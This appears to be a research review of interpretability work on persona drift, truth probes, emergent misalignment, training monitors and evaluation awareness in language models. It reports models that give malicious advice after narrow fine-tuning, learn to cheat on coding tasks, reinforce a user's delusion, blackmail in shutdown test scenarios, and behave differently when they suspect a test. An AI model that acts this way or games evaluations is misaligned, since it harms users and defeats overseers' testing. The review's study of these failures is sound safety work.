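The further a response lies along this direction, the more typical it is of the assistant and the less it resembles the other characters. Steering confirmed that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers prompted Qwen to act as a debugger and steered it away from the assistant end, it no longer said it was Qwen and introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter.

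To study drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness, the subject that reversed Gemma's truth direction.

The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just asked, whereas "drift" suggests a gradual slide. What the user asks does depend on the conversation so far. The truth direction's swings during the argument similarly depend on recent text.

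The axis measures distance from the assistant without identifying the new role. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all the roles, the correlation between distance and harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention called *activation capping*, which stops the model from moving too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

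Here *h* is the activation, ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length one, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening a new kind of mind, but with capping it replied more cautiously and did not reinforce the belief.

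The finding that coding keeps models in their usual persona may not extend to very long sessions. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real coding session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked the model questions at each one, such as which programming language it liked best. Compared with the same models after meaningless filler of equal length, 17 of 23 models departed noticeably from their usual assistant manner, often by the first point tested. These measurements cover only what the models wrote, so they do not show whether the activations had moved along the assistant axis.

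None of these experiments tracked both the axis and the truth direction through the same conversation. Researchers could test the link directly by replaying the chakras conversation while using capping to hold the model near the assistant end of the axis. If the margin stayed positive, a change of role would be at least part of the cause of the reversal.

### Using an old probe late in a conversation

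Long contexts can also make a probe fail without reversing its scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of those hidden in very long prompts, where the many harmless tokens lowered the average. Another probe, also trained on short prompts, used the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens and missed only 3.03% of the long attacks. Combining the scores differently fixed most of the problem, but it would not fix a reversal, where the scores themselves are backwards.

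A truth probe fitted in short contexts can still be informative about subjects the conversation has not touched, as it was for general facts in Gemma. On the subject being discussed, a high score is not good evidence that a statement is true, or that the model would treat it as true in other contexts. General facts are a poor test of the probe, because it would score them correctly even while its scores on the disputed subject were reversed. A better test would use questions on the same subject with known answers, asked in a copy of the conversation so that they don't affect the original. This is possible for chakras but much harder for consciousness, because people disagree about the answers.

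The reversal can be a useful signal. Suppose the margin for questions about the planets became negative at the ninth turn while the margin for chemistry stayed positive. We could then date a change in how the model treats astronomy to within a turn, but we could not tell whether the model had adopted Ptolemy's scheme or had only begun to role-play as Ptolemy.

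## Does a persona or fine-tuning change what a model represents as true?

A language model playing Aristotle will answer that the Sun orbits the Earth, even though it normally answers correctly. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model in such a role also comes to represent the character's outdated beliefs as true. They used ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

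### False claims that Darwin would have accepted

A role might raise or lower a truth probe's scores for every statement, which would not be evidence that the model had adopted the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of claim that are false today. Darwin would have accepted some of them, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" (physicists once thought a substance called the aether filled space). He would have rejected others on related topics, just as he would have rejected a claim that barnacles are plants. If a model took on Darwin's beliefs, the probe's scores should rise only for the claims he would have accepted. The study used 120 claims of each kind for each character.

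The probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements and read the activation at the last token of each claim. To compare models, the researchers rescaled its raw score *s*:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F),

where F is the model's average score for false statements and T its average for true ones. The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If F is −2 and T is 3, a claim with a raw score of −1 gets 0.2. The *lift* is the change in this score after the model has been trained.

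The researchers also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they inserted a claim into the model's earlier reply and then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B answer every question about its identity in character. The prompt also raised the accepted claims relative to the rejected ones for all 15 characters, but not enough to place the accepted claims among the true statements.

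A separate probe distinguished claims the character would accept from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost at a right angle to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). The activations therefore represent what a character would accept separately from what the model treats as true. A detector trained on Ptolemaic and Copernican claims could likewise tell accepted claims from rejected ones without showing that the model had adopted either astronomy.

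### Three kinds of training

Sturgeon and colleagues then changed the model's weights in three ways. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character. *Character training* began with a written description of the character's voice and worldview. The model was trained to prefer replies that fitted the description over its own out-of-character replies, and then trained on descriptions of itself in the role. The third method used harmful medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

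| Training | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

These rows are not directly comparable. The first two cover claims from the character's era. In the emergent misalignment row, the lift covers false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two figures cover 13 categories of claim, including ordinary facts. The +0.124 is also a different quantity, the difference between accepted and rejected claims at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, which Sturgeon and colleagues also used for emergent misalignment, the same difference was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning.

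There is good evidence that persona fine-tuning is shallow. The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of claims that are still true, but only 14.2% of outdated ones. They often withdrew an outdated claim while staying in character.

Character training raised the scores of outdated claims and also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected. After training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. A change of frame should have both effects, but the scores of modern truths did not fall when the researchers used the original model's probe.

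Emergent misalignment had the broadest effect on the truth scores. After training on bad medical advice alone, the lift was +0.29 for denials of atrocities and +0.16 for conspiracy theories, but only +0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The amount of training does not explain the difference from role-play. When the researchers trained two models on 7,049 examples each, the lift was +0.17 for the one trained to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace and +0.44 for the one trained on bad medical advice. Still, a lift of 0.28 is only a little over a quarter of the gap between the average scores of false and true statements. The defence rate adds little evidence, because the misaligned model also defended ordinary factual errors whose scores had hardly changed.

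Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, but the amount of rotation is a poor measure of how far a model's view of the world has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine similarity between the old and new directions of about 0.58 (55 degrees) at layer 56 after emergent misalignment, and about 0.97 (14 degrees) at layer 30 after persona fine-tuning. They suggest that emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview, while persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains. But these figures come from different layers. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training, so character training rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did.

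It also makes lift harder to measure, because a probe retrained on each model might detect a different property in each. The researchers checked this by applying the original probe to the misaligned model. The lift for denials of atrocities grew from +0.29 to +0.48, so retraining the probe had not created the lift.

### Why did role-play reverse the truth direction in Gemma?

These results seem to conflict with *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which found that Gemma's truth direction reversed and attributed the reversal to role-play. However, the two experiments differ in several ways.

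| | Historical characters | Reversing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| context | a description of the character, or up to 32 biographical questions and answers | a conversation about the disputed subject |
| what the probe scored | short statements in the user's message | yes-or-no questions with each possible answer |
| token read | the last token of the statement | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply |

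Placing the claim in the user's message probably does not explain the results. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their analysis with the statements in the model's own turn, and the results did not change significantly.

What the model had already said may matter more. Gemma's side of each conversation contained the disputed claims, whereas a model that has only been told it is Darwin has not yet said anything about the aether. The persona fine-tuning may not have supplied such claims either, because all 15 characters answered the same 300 questions. One was about a smell that brings back a place. The questions had to suit both Thucydides and Richard Nixon, so they probably covered little Victorian physics.

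The choice of token could matter as well. The activation at "Yes" may depend heavily on whether that answer fits the conversation so far, whereas the activation at the end of a full statement also reflects the statement's content. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one model play Darwin and defend the aether for several turns, then scoring the same claim both as a statement and as an answer to a question.

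### A persona behind the bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on car-maintenance advice for ten ways to get money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first.

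Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's pre-training text. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is strong evidence that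 the feature helps cause the misalignment, and it suggests that training on bad car advice can change answers about banks because representing a villain helps the model predict the bad advice, so training strengthens a representation that also affects answers on other topics.

The features do not show that the model's representation of truth changed. Steering with the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. The persona features come from GPT-4o and the truth measurements from open models, so it is also unclear whether the persona features cause the lift that Sturgeon and colleagues found.

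Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and tests them by intervening on them, with matched random directions as controls. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

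According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in every model tested, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. This is closer to one frame replacing another than if a single feature had become stronger. But most of the 200 features that changed most had no apparent connection with alignment, and many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of the prompt.

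Fine-tuning on the same data can change a model differently depending on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the model became broadly misaligned and its activations moved towards the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, did not produce broad misalignment, and the activations moved away from that persona. A second measurement confirmed the difference between the methods, but not the direction of movement.

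### Did the features give early warning?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was more active even though the model scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was therefore more sensitive than the test questions. But each mixture produced a separate model, so this result does not show that the feature becomes more active before misaligned answers appear within a single training run.

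The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the usual misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. This case is more convincing evidence that the feature can serve as a warning.

To find the features, the researchers needed questions that brought out the bad behaviour. They partly removed this dependence by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But someone would have had to read the list and recognise which features mattered, and testing their effects by steering still required a known behaviour to measure.

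### Locating the change within a training run

Broad misalignment seems to appear late in fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps during 40-step runs on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Learning the narrow task and becoming broadly misaligned are therefore partly separate.

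Whether the second event is a sudden internal transition is less certain. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a small LoRA adapter turned sharply as misalignment emerged. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn using the adapter's weights *v* at step *t* and five steps to either side:

c_t = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

c_t is −1 if training continues in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They found a spike near step 200 of the first phase but none later, and concluded that such signals do not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

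Their study also shows that a difference in style can look like a deeper change. About 40 examples of safe advice initially seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that 120 examples of secure code realigned GPT-4o, and matching lengths would be a useful control there too.

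Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for whole training runs. They first found directions in the original model for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting prompts that encouraged and discouraged each one. At every checkpoint *k*, they averaged the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far it had moved along each direction:

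drift along trait *i* = (h_k − h_0) · d_i,

where h_k and h_0 are the averages at that checkpoint and before fine-tuning, and d_i is the trait's direction. A statistical model then estimated the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if that share was above 6%.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones, across three datasets it had not seen. A monitor using seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered. The researchers also trained models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. A detector that measured only the amount of drift could easily have raised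 a false alarm on the model trained on safe answers.

The monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the model's behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. When applied without adjustment to a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, though retraining it on data from that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning.

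### Which features are really new?

These monitors follow directions chosen in advance. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. Crosscoders, described in an earlier section, seem well suited to this, but a feature may not be new even if its output vector has shrunk to zero for the original model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and traced many false "new" features to the usual training penalty. For each feature, the penalty is

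f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where *f* is the feature's activation and the other terms are the lengths of its two output vectors. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, training may shrink its base vector to zero to save on the penalty. The feature then appears to be absent from the base model. The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One feature with two vectors of length 1 costs 2*f*, and so do two separate features with one vector each, so nothing discourages the crosscoder from listing the same concept once for each model.

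To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each apparently new feature had to be scaled to explain the base model's activations, and did the same for the chat model. For a truly new feature, the ratio of the base model's number to the chat model's should be close to zero. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had marked as new failed this test.

The fix was to replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. Splitting a concept in two then uses up two of those places instead of one, and nothing directly pushes a vector toward zero. Most of the new features found this way passed. One was active when a user stated something false, and another was much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?"

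The researchers also tested whether the new features affected the chat model's predictions. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of a reply, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

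Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in new situations. This distinction is central to emergent misalignment, because the evidence suggests that the persona existed before fine-tuning.

### What a simple subtraction reveals

A much cruder comparison can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words and used them to steer the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had been chosen at random. Steering made the same model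 recommend high-growth stocks when it was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of 33 models after sending each one up to five prompts. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The method works well partly because the training data were uniform. If every example concerns finance, a model can reduce its loss by representing finance regardless of the input. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the agent no longer identified the purpose reliably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment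 also comes from narrowly trained models, so changes caused by broader training may be harder to detect.

The traces also reveal the subject of the training more readily than the assumptions behind it. A model fine-tuned only on Copernican astronomy and one fine-tuned only on Ptolemaic astronomy would probably both produce words such as "Sun" and "planet".

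## Is there an internal sign that a reasoning model has changed its approach?

A model can also change its approach partway through a single problem, without anyone adding to its context. Reasoning models write text called a *reasoning trace* before they answer, and in 2025 DeepSeek drew attention to traces in which a model wrote "Wait" and began to re-evaluate its work. Researchers now call these passages "aha" moments, after the human experience of suddenly seeing a problem differently.

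A "change of approach" can refer to three events that need not occur together. Suppose a model must find the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. It may write "wait" but only recheck its arithmetic. It may switch strategies, for example from prime factorization to Euclid's algorithm, which uses repeated division. Or it may solve the problem because it switched. Both methods give 18, so even a real switch may not explain why the model got the right answer.

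### What the written traces show

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for these events in more than a million traces. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. At each of 20 checkpoints, they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is. They also tested two larger models on the mathematics problems.

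A trace counted as containing a shift only if it contained both a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier idea or changing method. Software searched for the phrases, and GPT-4o judged the revisions. Doubtful cases counted as no shift.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
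| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across all three tasks, the small model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The mathematics results are better evidence that shifts accompany wrong answers. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right twice as often as those without. But once the researchers controlled for clue and temperature, the advantage shrank to about 3 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

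Lower accuracy does not show that the shifts did harm, because a model that runs into difficulty on one attempt is more likely both to change its approach and to fail, even if its other attempts at the same problem go smoothly.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined a stricter "aha" moment, which is closer to the third event. Earlier checkpoints must consistently fail the problem and rarely shift, and at the current checkpoint

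P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ.

Suppose two of eight traces contain a shift, and the only correct answer is in one of those two. Accuracy is 1/2 among the traces with a shift and 1/8 across all eight, a difference of 0.375. This exceeds the usual threshold of 0.125, although a further statistical check would reject a result that rested on one trace. Only 1.79% of samples met the definition. Even those samples do not show that the shift produced the correct answer, because the definition compares different traces.

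Prompting the model to reconsider was more useful. When the researchers had it answer again after a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt alone.

The shift labels depend heavily on GPT-4o. Its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but the sample was small and the humans often disagreed with one another (their average agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The main conclusion held when the researchers used the phrases alone or the strict definition. But all of these detectors rely on what the model writes, so they would miss a change of strategy that isn't mentioned in the text.

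It is also unclear how far the results apply to stronger models. Mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens, and the crossword prompt included an instruction to write a set phrase and start again whenever a check failed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o also rarely shifted under similar conditions, though the paper gives conflicting rates for R1.

Revision looks more useful in newer models. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a phrase through pictures, layout and puns. Solving a rebus often requires reinterpreting a clue, which is closer to a change of representation than rechecking a sum is. The researchers tracked each model's candidate answer, the evidence it was using, and how well the two fitted. Where they could compare first and final answers, every model's final answers were more accurate. But models sometimes failed to adopt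 better interpretations they had found. This happened with 7.7% of the better interpretations GPT-5.5 found and 60.2% of those Doubao 2.1 Pro found. Guo and colleagues caution that written traces cannot establish whether an "aha" moment happened inside the model.

### Directions that make a model reconsider

Several groups have looked for the internal cause of these passages. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025) studied *backtracking*, which they define as abandoning the current approach and trying another. They averaged a model's activations during and just before passages that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, then subtracted the model's overall average activation. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of distilled versions of R1 (smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces) made them backtrack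 more on new problems, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

The signal appears before the model begins to backtrack in its text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the direction worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The direction did not work simply by raising the score of "wait" as the next word.

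The direction is an unreliable detector of backtracking, though. It was active through much of the text whether or not the model was about to backtrack, and it was sometimes inactive when the model did backtrack. Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering mainly by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", which is evidence for the first of the three events. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the backtracking direction did.

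In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) distinguished some of the behaviours that follow the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder on a distilled Llama model and its base version, then selected the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. They steered the model with each feature as it worked on one problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. Some features made the model go back to its initial approach, others made it double-check or express uncertainty, and several only made it repeat "wait". Steering with four features on 100 mathematics problems made the answers 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% with three of these features and fell to 61% with the fourth.

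Checking an answer and changing approach are also hard to tell apart inside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one activation per reasoning step. They had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or neither. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably, and both kinds were clearly separate from the rest. The researchers then removed a reflection direction *w*, with length one, from each step's activation *h*:

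h′ = h − w(wᵀh).

The model checked its work less often, and amplifying the direction made it check more. In the worked example, the final answer was the same either way.

A model can use more reflective wording while its reasoning gets worse. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active features in a distilled model made its text longer, with more signs of self-reflection but less information.

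### Reasoning or its vocabulary?

Features that seem to represent reasoning may respond only to the way reasoning is usually written. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became noticeably more active when the researchers inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text.

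The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. A language model wrote ordinary texts meant to activate each feature, and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. The model found such counterexamples for every feature, so none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on opening phrases such as "Let's break down".

Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a strength of 3 along one direction. The content of the reasoning has the same total strength (the square root of the summed squares), but it varies from trace to trace and is spread over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every feature and sets any feature below 0.5 to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 2.5 and the content disappears.

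This is a serious objection to treating a single feature as a sign of reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, however, information about reasoning could still be distributed across many features. The objection also does not directly refute the backtracking direction, which came from averaged activations instead of a sparse autoencoder.

### What base models already contain

Ward and colleagues computed nearly the same backtracking direction from base Llama 3.1 8B by running it on the distilled model's traces. This direction made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the direction computed from the distilled model itself. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that the distilled model had learned to use as a trigger for backtracking.

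In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether steering could make base models reason like their trained versions. The base model wrote the text. Where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers added one of 5 to 15 vectors, each for a kind of reasoning step, and used the reasoning model's activations to choose which. They measured success by

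recovery = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is a model's accuracy. On school arithmetic, one base model scored 51.9%, its steered version 68.1% and the reasoning model 74.7%, so steering recovered 71% of the gap.

Average recovery was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning but 11% for four distilled ones. It was close to zero for the pair of Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied. Distillation may teach a model new ways of reasoning, or the vectors may not capture what the distilled models do. The results for reinforcement learning suggest that a change of approach often relies on an operation the base model already had.

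### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A model might also reconsider because its activations carry a signal that its answer is probably wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces into sections that each contained an intermediate answer. They then trained small probes on the activation at the end of each section to predict whether its answer was correct. For a distilled Llama model, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on those mathematics problems scored only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

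Some of the information was available before the model wrote the answer. A tenth of the way through a section, a probe's accuracy was already within 14 percentage points of its 79% peak. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that the autoencoder's features predicted the correctness of single steps at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common label.

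Zhang, Chen and colleagues also stopped the model once the probe was confident in an answer, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. When not stopped, the model often kept working after its activations indicated that its answer was right. It seems to make poor use of this information, so a low probe score is not a reliable sign that the model is about to reconsider.

### A new representation or another attempt?

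These signals are better evidence of a decision to check or retry than of a new representation of the problem. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the backtracking direction over ten kinds of tasks, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving, which should have cancelled out most of what was specific to any one problem. The direction therefore cannot show that a model has switched from using prime factors to using Euclid's algorithm. On the five tests, these signals provide some evidence for timing and cause but very little for content.

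To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a problem with two known representations. One candidate is the puzzle of whether dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A solver can treat this as fitting pieces into a shape and try one arrangement after another, or it can count colours. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, which makes an exact cover impossible. This puzzle is probably in the models' training data, so researchers should use unfamiliar boards.

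They would train one probe to read the arrangement of dominoes from the activations and another to read the difference between the two colours. The training traces should use each method from the start, without words like "wait". The researchers would then let the model solve new boards freely and record

lag = t_words − t_representation,

where t_representation is the token at which the colour probe's signal overtakes the arrangement probe's, and t_words is the token at which the model first writes that it should reconsider. If the colour signal takes over at token 200 and "wait" appears at token 212, the lag is 12 and the representation changed first. A negative lag would suggest that the model decided to retry and only then found the new representation. If "wait" appeared and the colour signal never took over, the model had only checked its work or tried another arrangement.

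*Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "wait" that need separate analysis. One comes before a jump in the probability of the answer, when the model is usually still exploring, and the other comes after the jump and introduces a check. The colour probe may also respond to the words "black" and "white" themselves, so only a signal that rises before the model writes them would count as early evidence.

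Timing alone would not show what caused the change, because a model's trace feeds into its later computation, so writing "wait" might help cause the new representation. Researchers could block the word and see whether the colour signal still became dominant. They could also steer the model along the backtracking direction to see whether this changed the representation or only produced more attempts to place dominoes. In a garden-path sentence, the experimenter chooses the word that forces a new reading, but here the model could switch at any point, perhaps without writing anything to mark it.

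## Can a monitor tell when a model comes to see its situation differently?

A language model that handles a company's email may come across a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Blackmail could harm people if the emails are real, but they may be part of a safety test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's representation that it is being tested. It matters to developers because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass the test and still be dangerous in ordinary use.

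This change is narrower than the move from Ptolemy to Copernicus, but a single new assumption can still alter how the model treats everything else in its context. The change is also hard to isolate, because tests often contain multiple-choice options or suspiciously convenient emails. A signal that responds to these features could separate tests from real use even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation.

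### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. The probes also worked on new prompts of both kinds. They classified many prompts from existing deception tests as tests, which suggests that models may recognise them as such. Success on new prompts shows that a probe has not simply memorised phrases, but it could still be responding to a style that most tests share.

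Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 safety report, was the company's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the features that grew included some for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety. Steering can show whether these features affect behaviour.

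Features of this kind were active when Sonnet 4.5 read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

The feature labels leave the cause of the misbehaviour uncertain. A feature for suspicious content would help a model recognise both tests and real scams. With the feature suppressed, the model may misbehave because it no longer suspects a test, or because it no longer notices that someone is trying to manipulate it. Researchers could separate these explanations by suppressing only features that respond to testing itself and checking whether the model still recognises ordinary fraud.

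### How often newer models suspect a test

In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher when the scenario involved resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy.

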